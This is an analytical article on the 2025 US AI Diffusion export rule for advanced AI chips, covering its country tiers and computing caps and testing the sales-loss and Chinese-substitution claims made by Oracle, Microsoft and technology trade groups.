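# How Oracle, Microsoft and US Technology Trade Groups Responded to the AI Diffusion Rule

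## What the rule limited and who objected

The AI Diffusion rule was a United States export regulation that set worldwide limits on sales of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, and formally published it two days later. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups and capped the computing power that could go to the middle group, which included most of the world. Oracle, Microsoft and two trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), publicly objected. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial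 Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported that BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI developers link by the thousand in data centres to train and run models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best known, the H100.

### Why the limits reached beyond China

The US government had already restricted these chips for more than two years. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export them to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to any company, wherever it operated, with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

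Selling restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country already required a licence, but a seller shipping to a country without controls had no reason to apply unless it knew who owned the buyer. Without an application, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had nothing to examine. BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. This is diversion, the passing of exported chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. With a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would see where the chips were going and who would use them.

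A Chinese firm can also train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them from a data centre abroad. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited both practices in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 2 January 2025 and called for a global response.

BIS also worried about where the most advanced models would be located. Training one takes a very large cluster of chips and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere. BIS therefore wanted the largest clusters in countries where it saw little risk of diversion or misuse, and it added a separate licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also accepted that American developers might need big clusters overseas and that foreign users could not get the full benefit of AI without chips,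 so for most countries it limited the number of chips and attached conditions to sales instead of banning them.

### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, but made exceptions that removed most of the burden for favoured buyers. Companies and the press soon called the three resulting groups "tiers".

Tier 1 consisted of 18 close partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The White House wrote in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that no restrictions applied to chip sales to these countries, but the regulation was a little stricter. Buyers had to certify that they would not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips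 to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The exception for these countries also depended on where the parent company was based, so an Indian company's data centre in France did not qualify.

Tier 3 included Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. BIS kept the existing near-ban on them.

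Every other country fell into Tier 2. The National (2025), an Emirati newspaper, listed Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia among them. Counts of the group vary, partly because BIS defined it by exclusion. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote of 140 "other" countries without explaining the count, and he was describing a draft of the rule. The 20 countries favoured in that draft, listed in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), included Switzerland and Poland, which are not on the final list of favoured countries.

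### How BIS counted chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that can be added up across different chips. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP per chip, or 1,600 for chips with enough computing power for their size.

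An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the cap of 790 million TPP for a Tier 2 country equals about 50,000 H100s, and the yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP for a small buyer equals about 1,700. The White House gave the same round numbers for "advanced GPUs" without naming a model. The limits cover fewer chips if each chip is more powerful. For chips with twice the H100's TPP, the country cap would cover about 25,000.

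### The routes into a Tier 2 country

A supplier had four ways to supply chips to a customer in Tier 2, apart from an exception for chips passing through factories and warehouses.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Licence under the country cap | Buyers without approved status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | About 50,000 |
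| National validated end user | Approved data centre operators from outside Tier 3 | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | Approved operators from the US or Tier 1 | A share of the operator's own total | Depends on the operator's size |

Small orders needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) specifies that each buyer had to certify that it was within its own yearly allowance, which the bureau counted at the level of the ultimate parent company. The seller had to ship directly, not through a distributor. These orders did not count against the country cap, so thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have bought about as many chips in a single year as the whole cap allowed.

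For larger purchases by ordinary buyers, BIS would presume approval until licences for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, and refuse applications after that. BIS described this cap as a single cumulative allowance for the three years to the end of 2027, but elsewhere in the rule it referred to adding up licences by calendar year. A government that gave Washington security assurances about the chips could have its country's cap doubled, to about 100,000 H100s.

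In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS confirmed that neither kind of validated end user, or approved operator, drew on the host country's allocation. A country could therefore hold more chips than its cap, which matters for any estimate of lost sales. Several national validated end users could operate in one country, each with its own allowance. BIS estimated the cluster needed to train the most advanced models and set the allowances to stay about 12 months behind it. However, the operator's government first needed an arrangement with the United States.

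Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status suited companies with data centres in many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation let a UVEU build across Tier 1 and Tier 2 on a single authorisation, but the company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in Tier 2 countries combined, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The White House fact sheet gave only the 7% figure.

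Because these limits were percentages, larger operators could place more computing power abroad. An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could place 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them. A company a tenth of that size could place up to 7,000 in a single Tier 2 country. Either company would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full 25%.

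Approved status came with security conditions. Operators had to meet the standard of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. They also had to vet staff, report twice a year on where their chips were, and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. BIS restricted chip rental too. Operators needed permission to train the most advanced models for customers from outside the US and Tier 1, but they could still rent out chips to run finished models.

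### The objectors

Oracle sells database and business software and rents out computing power from data centres around the world, competing with larger cloud companies. Glueck made the company's public case in three posts on its website.

Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies that run data centres worldwide. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's vice chairman and president, Brad Smith, put the company's spending on AI infrastructure at $80 billion for the year, more than half of it in the United States. Microsoft and Oracle both buy AI chips in bulk and sell access to them, so the rules for approved operators affected them most directly.

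SIA, whose members account for over 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, spoke for the chip sellers. Many of its members make no AI chips, but for those that do, the country cap restricted the customers they could supply. ITI represents a wider range of technology companies, including Amazon and Meta. Microsoft is also a member, so ITI's letter and Smith's posts are not wholly independent of each other.

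Their main public statements ran from December 2024 to May 2025:

- **19 December 2024:** Glueck's first post, on the draft rule.
- **20 December 2024:** letter to the White House from SIA, ITI and three other associations, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024).
- **3 January 2025:** Smith's post on American AI policy.
- **5 January 2025:** second Oracle post, by Glueck (2025), *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*.
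- **6 January 2025:** SIA's first statement.
- **6 or 7 January 2025:** letter to Raimondo from ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman.
- **13 January 2025:** SIA's second statement, *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).
- **13 January 2025:** letter to President Biden from SIA, ITI and four other associations, *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025).
- **4 February 2025:** third Oracle post, by Glueck (2025), *America Last*.
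- **27 February 2025:** Microsoft's post by Smith, addressed to the new administration.
- **15 April 2025:** SIA's formal comments to BIS, Semiconductor Industry Association (2025).
- **8 May 2025:** Smith's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Press reports conflict on the date of ITI's letter. The Reuters story *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* (Freifeld, 2025) gives 7 January, while Fox News called it a Monday letter, which would make it 6 January.

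Half of these statements came out before BIS released the final text and were based on drafts or reports of drafts. Some details then changed. On 5 January Glueck expected companies to have 60 days to comply and complained that there was no comment period. BIS gave them 120 days from publication and took comments until the middle of May, receiving 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It also made the rule stricter by dropping Switzerland and Poland from the favoured list.

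## The claim that American companies would lose sales

Oracle, Microsoft and SIA all predicted lost sales, but for different reasons. Ken Glueck of Oracle argued that the rule shrank the market American companies could legally serve. SIA mainly objected that fixed quotas would change who bought chips and when, even in sales that posed no security problem. Brad Smith of Microsoft thought customers would turn away from American suppliers once they doubted future supply, which could happen even where no limit had been reached.

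### The 80% figure

On 5 January 2025 Glueck wrote that the rule had managed to "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent". He showed no calculation. The sentence's only footnote links to a Wall Street Journal article, and the link's wording points to an interview with Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. Ward and Fitch (2024) reported her view that holding China back was "a fool's errand" and that federal money for chipmaking mattered more than export controls. That fits Glueck's general argument but doesn't support his number. *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* (Nenni), a post on an industry forum, reproduces most of the article. It doesn't mention the diffusion rule, and its only 80% figure is the share of Chips Act funding that Congress set aside for production.

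Glueck may have reached the figure by counting countries. In February he put 18 countries in Tier 1, about 143 in Tier 2 and 23 in Tier 3, and 143 out of 184 is 78%. But he never gave this as the source, and it would be a poor measure of sales because countries such as India and Yemen buy different numbers of chips.

The location of AI chips suggests that the largest possible loss was much smaller than 80%. In a panel for *EMERGENCY EDITION*, ChinaTalk's podcast episode on the rule, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, assumed that more than 75% of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States and the other Tier 1 countries. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also placed most existing and planned AI data centre capacity there, mainly in the United States. If Heim was right,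 even a complete ban on sales to Tier 2 would have closed off less than a quarter of the market, measured by the location of computing power, and the rule was well short of a ban. Sales in Tier 2 might have grown faster than elsewhere, but they would have had to grow enormously to make 80% plausible.

### "Three and a half" countries

A month later Glueck calculated how the rule's limits would affect American companies with UVEU status. Such a company with 100 units of AI computing power may place up to 50 outside the United States, including up to 25 in Tier 2 countries and up to 7 in any one Tier 2 country. Glueck divided 25 by 7, got 3.57, and concluded that the 7% limit "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half".

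The division is right, but the conclusion is wrong because the company doesn't have to fill any country to the 7-unit limit. If it did, its 25 units would fill three countries and about half of a fourth. It could instead put 5 units in each of five countries, or 1 unit in each of 25. Spread evenly over all 143 countries, the allowance comes to about 0.17 units per country, or roughly 1,750 H100s in each for an operator with the equivalent of one million H100s.

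Every approved operator also had its own allowance. Glueck named Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as likely UVEUs. If each owned 100 units, the four could together place 28 in the same country without any counting toward that country's cap. Other buyers there could still have obtained chips in other ways.

Glueck also warned that Tier 1 countries would have to compete for the 25 units left after an operator had used its full Tier 2 allowance. That is true within a single operator's data centres, but a French company could still buy chips directly from Nvidia, and those chips would not count against any cloud company's share.

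Cloud companies build large clusters where power and land are available rather than spreading chips evenly, so a company that wanted one big regional hub could hit the 7% limit while its total for Tier 2 was still low. The limit was tightest for smaller operators, because 7% might not be enough for a single large cluster.

Glueck had a better argument about the percentage limits. He argued that whether a given number of chips in a country is a danger doesn't depend on what their owner does with other chips at home. An operator with one million H100s, for example, could have at most 70,000 of them in a single Tier 2 country. If it installed another 100,000 in the United States to run video games and office software, that limit would rise to 77,000, even though nothing about security in the Tier 2 country had changed.

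The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States and Tier 1, which was also one of BIS's aims. They are hard to defend as a measure of the risk of diversion from a particular country.

### How quotas could distort the market

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed its formal comments a month before the deadline so that the Trump administration could act before companies had to comply. It argued that the country cap would lead applicants to file earlier and request larger quantities, both to secure their own share and to block competitors.

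The regulation gave companies some reason to apply early and ask for too many chips. BIS (2025) counted chips towards the cap when it licensed them, not when they arrived, so an early applicant could use up quota with chips it would not receive for months. As a safeguard, applicants had to attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in it. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so companies risked fairly little by ordering more than they needed.

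SIA also warned that a single hyperscaler could use up a country's whole cap. The quantities are realistic, since Patel and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 GB200s or 13,000 GB300s, two of Nvidia's newer chips, would use up the cap and cost around $1 billion. But hyperscalers were the companies most likely to get UVEU status, which would have taken their chips out of the cap, so SIA's warning applies to a large company that lacked approval or was still waiting for it. BIS planned to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days, though Patel and colleagues doubted that the four departments involved would move so quickly.

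SIA called it inequitable that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. India has about 2,000 times as many people, so it could quickly reach a cap that Luxembourg might never reach. A uniform cap is easier to justify on security grounds, since a cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in either country. But it matched commercial demand poorly, and sales in a large country would have depended heavily on how many operators won approval.

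SIA complained about how the diffusion rule would count chips still in production. A day after publishing that rule, BIS published one on chip factories, which presumed that many unfinished chips were advanced AI chips unless the maker could show otherwise. Chips often cross several borders before they are finished. In a hypothetical example from SIA, chips with a true TPP of 0.9 million would count as 2.7 million across all the countries they passed through. SIA predicted that shipments of unfinished chips alone would push countries with large chip factories and packaging plants over their caps.

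That prediction looks overstated. An exception in the diffusion rule let private companies ship chips without a licence for development, production or storage, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards the caps. SIA objected elsewhere in its comments that the exception did not cover repair, refurbishment or checking. Repeated counting could therefore have affected shipments outside the exception, but SIA did not estimate how many there would be.

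### Fixed allowances and faster chips

SIA's criticism of the small-order exception is easier to verify. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and those members expected future products to double or triple it again. At that pace, the exception's fixed allowances would soon cover far fewer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Small-order allowance, per buyer per year | Country cap, 2025–27 |
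|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 1,700 chips | About 50,000 chips |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 450 chips | About 13,200 chips |
| A chip with four times the H100's TPP | 63,200 | About 425 chips | About 12,500 chips |

The GB300 row follows from Patel and colleagues' estimate that 13,166 of these chips would fill the cap.

The total allowed stays the same, so a buyer of 425 faster chips gets as much computing power as a buyer of 1,700 H100s. But customers want more computing power each year, and an allowance that covers an ordinary business in 2025 may not cover the same business in 2027. BIS accounted for this growth by letting the allowance for each approved national operator rise eightfold by 2027, but it kept the small-order allowance and the country cap flat.

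Glueck had dismissed the small-order exception in January as "essentially a null set". He was describing a draft that, by his account, applied one limit to all of a country's suppliers combined. The final rule gave each buyer its own allowance, which was much more generous. According to Patel and colleagues, the rule's defenders argued that most GPU shipments were below this threshold. If so, most orders would not have needed a licence, but the few large orders might still have contained most of the computing power.

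SIA also objected that the exception excluded sales through distributors. BIS wanted sellers to know who would end up using the chips. SIA replied that a manufacturer of data centre equipment usually knows this even when a distributor handles the sale, because it has to match the equipment to the customer's networking and power supply. The rule would still have required licences for these sales, which meant extra work for both sides and possibly some delayed orders.

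### Microsoft and customer confidence

Smith argued in his February 2025 post for Microsoft that customers who move their business onto a cloud service have to believe they will be able to buy more capacity there in later years. He wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries now worried they would not be able to, and that the rule would encourage them to look elsewhere.

Smith compared this with Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion that year. The week before, he had joined the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland. Workers in Indiana were making electrical generators for shipment to Poland, so American manufacturers outside the chip industry could also lose sales if such projects stopped. Smith did not put a value on the generator orders. Some of that business would presumably have survived if Microsoft had built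 the same capacity in another country.

Probably none of the rule's limits would have stopped the Polish expansion. Smith wrote that the "solid majority" of Microsoft's computing power would remain in the United States, so the requirement to keep half of it there did not constrain the company. If spending is a rough guide to computing power, the 7% limit for a single Tier 2 country would have allowed $5.6 billion of Microsoft's $80 billion budget for the year, eight times the Polish investment. The comparison is loose, because BIS measured all the AI chips a company owned and not one year's spending, but the gap is wide. Patel and colleagues estimated that the major American hyperscalers would stay safely below the 25% limit for all Tier 2 countries combined over the next few years. Microsoft would have come close to a limit only in Malaysia, where they judged that its planned investments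 would take it "right up against the line".

Smith's argument could still hold if Microsoft didn't reach a limit in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its three-year limits would give industry predictability, but it declined to set limits for the years after 2027. The regulation also allowed BIS, in some cases, to end a UVEU's right to operate in a country if that country's arrangement with the US government broke down. A Polish company planning ten years ahead therefore had some reason to be uneasy.

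The weakness is in the evidence. Smith did not name a customer that had cancelled or postponed a purchase. He relied on his own account of what customers feared, and on the question he said Poland's leaders were asking about why an ally had landed in Tier 2. (Poland had company. SIA counted more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2, though the correct number is 19.)

Exports of these chips to two of the countries on Smith's list, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, already needed licences, which also complicates his case. Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the UAE and could now get a single approval for data centres around the world. The rule might therefore have made it easier for a company with UVEU status to supply those two countries.

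### Oracle's plans in Malaysia

Oracle appears to have had much more at stake in a single country. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of a podcast interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Oracle planned to put 20% of its capacity in Malaysia, nearly three times the 7% limit. In their written analysis, Patel and colleagues say only that Oracle was "way over the limitations".

The 20% figure rests on an outside analyst's remark, reported second-hand. When Oracle announced a Malaysian cloud region in October 2024, it described a "multi-billion dollar investment", which Fortune (2024) put at $6.5 billion. Neither description gives a share of Oracle's AI computing power, and Glueck's posts of January and February 2025 do not mention Malaysia.

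If that estimate is about right, the rule would have forced a drastic change. An operator with 20 units in Malaysia and 80 elsewhere would have had to cut the Malaysian total to about 6, which is 7% of the new total of 86. To keep all 20, it would have had to expand from 80 units to about 266 elsewhere.

Later reporting makes a large Malaysian share plausible. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, as Oracle's largest GPU customer and credited the companies' relationship with making Johor, in southern Malaysia, a leading AI hub. They expected the largest cluster involving both companies to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year. They also reported that ByteDance was widely believed to use most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia.

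Oracle earned revenue from ByteDance, but the US government wanted wider controls partly because Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad. Under the rule, approved operators could still rent chips to these companies for running finished models. If Oracle lost sales because ByteDance could no longer train its most advanced models in Malaysia, that would have been an intended effect of the rule. Glueck does not separate those sales from sales to banks and hospitals in his posts.

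Demand in the region turned out to exceed the cap. Tom's Hardware later reported that ByteDance would get access to 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, through another cloud operator in Malaysia. By Patel and colleagues' figures for those two chips, that is roughly two to three times what the country cap would have allowed. Under the rule, the operator would have needed approved status to buy them.

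### Estimates of the loss

Glueck, Smith and SIA gave no dollar estimate of lost sales in these posts and comments, and BIS gave none in its public guidance. The closest available figure is the value of a full country cap, which covers sales the rule allowed. At the price of about $30,000 per chip that Heim mentioned, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion, while Patel and colleagues valued a cap's worth of newer chips at around $1 billion. Estimating lost sales would require forecasting what each country would have bought beyond its cap, then subtracting what approved operators supplied instead.

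Patel and colleagues came closest to such a forecast. They expected AI chips to account for more than 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Tier 2 countries by 2027 and thought only part of it was at direct risk. They thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies would build more in Tier 1 and American hyperscalers would take over some projects elsewhere. They still expected a large effect on Nvidia in the medium term, mainly because Chinese companies would have less access to its chips and Western buyers would probably not make up the difference. Patel added on ChinaTalk that Nvidia could not simply send the same chips to the West, because data centre space there was short.

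Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the same panel, suggested checking the companies' warnings against what they told their shareholders. In the past, he said, companies had called an export control catastrophic in public and then told investors it would have no effect. At the time of the discussion, he had not seen any company warn its shareholders about the diffusion rule.

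## The claim that Chinese suppliers would take the market

Glueck, Smith and the trade associations predicted more than lost sales. They said that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, so the rule would help the country it was meant to hold back. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Buyers in Tier 2 countries would run short of American chips, or fear running short.
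2. Chinese companies could offer an adequate substitute.
3. Those companies could supply it abroad in quantity.
4. Buyers who switched would stay.

The rule never took effect, so nobody can observe how buyers would have reacted to it. But the claim's premises are about chips, factories and customers that existed regardless of the rule, and evidence about them has built up since.

In December 2024, SIIA, a software industry association, joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), ITI and two other groups in warning of "Chinese state-linked companies eager to fill the void". Glueck made the boldest prediction in January 2025, that the government was "likely handing most of the global AI and GPU market" to Chinese competitors. In its April 2025 comments, SIA worried that customers would "design out" American technology by planning systems that didn't need it, even if the alternatives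 were less advanced and less secure. ITI said in a letter quoted by Fox News that a lost American advantage would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain".

### Shortages with and without a cap

Some buyers probably would have gone short, as the growth of demand in Malaysia suggests, and others had reason to fear it.

But chips were scarce, and *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by the American AI developer Anthropic, predicted that demand for advanced chips would exceed supply for years. A Tier 2 buyer might therefore have had to wait for Nvidia's chips even without a cap. Anthropic, which wanted BIS to keep the rule and tighten it, concluded that countries wanting large amounts of the best hardware would have to invest in American infrastructure and accept American export controls, because they had no other source.

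Anthropic had its own interests, since it competes with Chinese developers and complained in the same comment that American labs could not get enough computing power. Its conclusion also depends on the assumption that Chinese chips were not good enough, which Glueck disputed.

### Mario's Law

In December 2024 Glueck argued that an operator can make up for weaker GPUs by using more of them. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game character, because GPUs began as graphics chips. He argued that a buyer could therefore get the same total computing power from cheaper, subsidised chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2025 he conceded that Chinese technology "may be inferior for now" but said larger clusters would compensate.

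The arithmetic works up to a point. Anthropic compared Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's on 16-bit calculations:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Power in watts | Trillion operations per second, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

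On these figures, 3.2 of the 910Cs match one GB200 and together draw about 2,400 watts, twice as much as the GB200. A buyer with cheap electricity might accept that if the chips were cheap too. Anthropic also acknowledged that Huawei, despite its weaker individual chips, had nominally matched or beaten Nvidia's complete multi-chip systems, as one would expect if Glueck were right.

The number of extra chips keeps growing, though. Nvidia's performance per watt rose by 167% between the two generations in the table, while Huawei's rose by 14%. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, told a Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He drew these ratios from published specifications and product plans.

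Raw speed also overstates what a large cluster of weak chips can do. Glueck's example was 3D rendering, which programmers call "embarrassingly parallel" because each chip can finish its share of the work without results from the others. But chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, so a bigger cluster needs a faster network, and processors sit idle whenever the network falls behind. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

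Software is another obstacle, because a buyer changing suppliers may have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic cited a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, thought it would be years before Chinese hardware and software together offered a viable alternative. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) listed larger clusters and in-house memory among Huawei's efforts to address several of these weaknesses, though the company's chips still trailed Nvidia's best. Huawei planned to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027.

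Mario's Law is more convincing for running finished models, since an operator can send separate requests to separate small groups of chips. Many of the uses Glueck had in mind, such as fraud detection in banks, involve running finished models. But a bank with modest needs could probably have bought Nvidia chips under the small-order exception or rented them from an approved American operator. The buyers most likely to reach a limit wanted very large clusters, which is where Huawei's chips were the poorest substitute for Nvidia's.

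### How many chips Huawei could make

Replacing each American chip with three or more Chinese ones also means that Chinese factories must produce at least three times as many chips. Their output is limited partly by yield, the share of finished chips that work. Anthropic cited an estimate that the yield of Huawei's 910B had stayed at 20% between 2020 and 2025. At that yield, a factory must make five chips to get one that works. Export restrictions also keep Chinese factories from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

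Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 2026 chip output measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. The institute put American production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the American total. These are outside estimates, quoted by an advocate of export controls, and they leave out other Chinese chipmakers. But even if Huawei's output were several times the estimate, it would still be far below American production.

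If Tier 2 buyers wanted only a tenth of American production, about 689,000 chips, Huawei's entire output for the year would cover between 9% and 23% of that, even if it sold nothing in China. Glueck's prediction that Chinese companies would take most of the world market therefore could not have come true in 2026, whatever buyers wanted.

Chinese customers were also short of chips. Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had said publicly that limited access to advanced chips was a major constraint. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be around a third of the country's AI computing power. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to buy smuggled chips if Huawei could have filled their orders.

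China's own market offers Glueck some support. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relayed a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there. But the claim is the company's own and concerns its home market, where Huawei has evidently gained from Washington's limits on what Nvidia, its main competitor, can sell. Feith suspected that some officials in Beijing also wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips.

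Glueck argued in February 2025 that foreign customers' money would replace Chinese state subsidies and pay for better chips. That might matter over a decade, but money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint in the short run. Glueck himself had cited a $48 billion Chinese state fund for the chip industry, and Anthropic cited a projection that China would spend $76 billion on chipmaking over 2025 and 2026. Extra orders from abroad would not have let Huawei's manufacturers buy the lithography machines they lacked.

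*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that Huawei and other Chinese firms could not fill in for Nvidia "in the short term", because Huawei was at least one to two generations behind. But it also counts damage to relations with allies as a real drawback of the rule. Its judgment about Chinese supply seems about right for the years the caps covered, but leaves open what Huawei could supply later.

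### Offers in Egypt and Malaysia

By September 2026 Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in several Tier 2 countries but had no confirmed large sale. Its most detailed public offer was in Egypt. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a bid to install 2,008 Ascend chips within 12 months. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its newer 950DT chips for training models and 600 chips, a mix of 950DTs and older 910Bs, for running them. The sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

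The US State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. The offer appears to have succeeded, since Lee (2026) reported in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that the American side won the deal around the time of the Chinese president's visit.

According to Pixel Magazine, Huawei's bid offered only as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's top chips. An order for that many Nvidia chips would probably have used little or none of Egypt's cap because of the small-order exception.

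Malaysia was considering a larger purchase. Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project meant to give the country more control over national data (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had announced no decision. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

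The size of the country cap doesn't explain Malaysia's interest. The rule was no longer in effect, and cloud operators there were getting large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips. Even if Malaysia had spent the whole budget on those chips, it would have used only about half of a country cap, which Patel and colleagues estimate at $1 billion. A government that wants control over its data may distrust foreign suppliers for many reasons, and a quota would have added another. The Malaysian plan therefore fits Smith's argument about customer confidence better than Glueck's argument about market size.

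US restrictions, as well as short supply, may explain Huawei's lack of exports. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, it also issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, explains that the guidance in effect barred people anywhere in the world from using, selling, financing or servicing Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as well as comparable chips from other Chinese companies. BIS relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids knowingly dealing in goods that involve a breach of US export controls. BIS's existing licence exceptions did not apply.

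Under the guidance, a Malaysian operator that installed 910C chips would risk American penalties, and it may also depend on American suppliers for other equipment. The guidance probably deterred some buyers. It also gave the US government a way to oppose Chinese chips abroad without limiting sales of American ones.

### DeepSeek and the difference between models and chips

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published the rule. Glueck argued that the release confirmed Mario's Law, because early reports indicated that the company had trained a current model on older, less powerful GPUs. He said customers would turn to Chinese cloud companies offering models like DeepSeek's if American technology were unavailable.

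Those GPUs were American, however. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had assembled a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the export controls covered them, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. He estimated that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model with limited American hardware, but not that Huawei could replace that hardware.

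*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, said R1 had "dramatically lowered the barrier to AI diffusion globally". Efficient models help Glueck's case by making less powerful chips more useful, but they also weaken it because a Tier 2 country could do more with the American chips it was still allowed to buy.

In his Senate testimony of May 2025, *Winning the AI race*, Smith divided AI into infrastructure such as chips and data centres, a platform layer of models, and the applications that run on them. American companies can lose customers in one layer and keep them in another. For example, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them on Nvidia chips, including in an American company's data centre.

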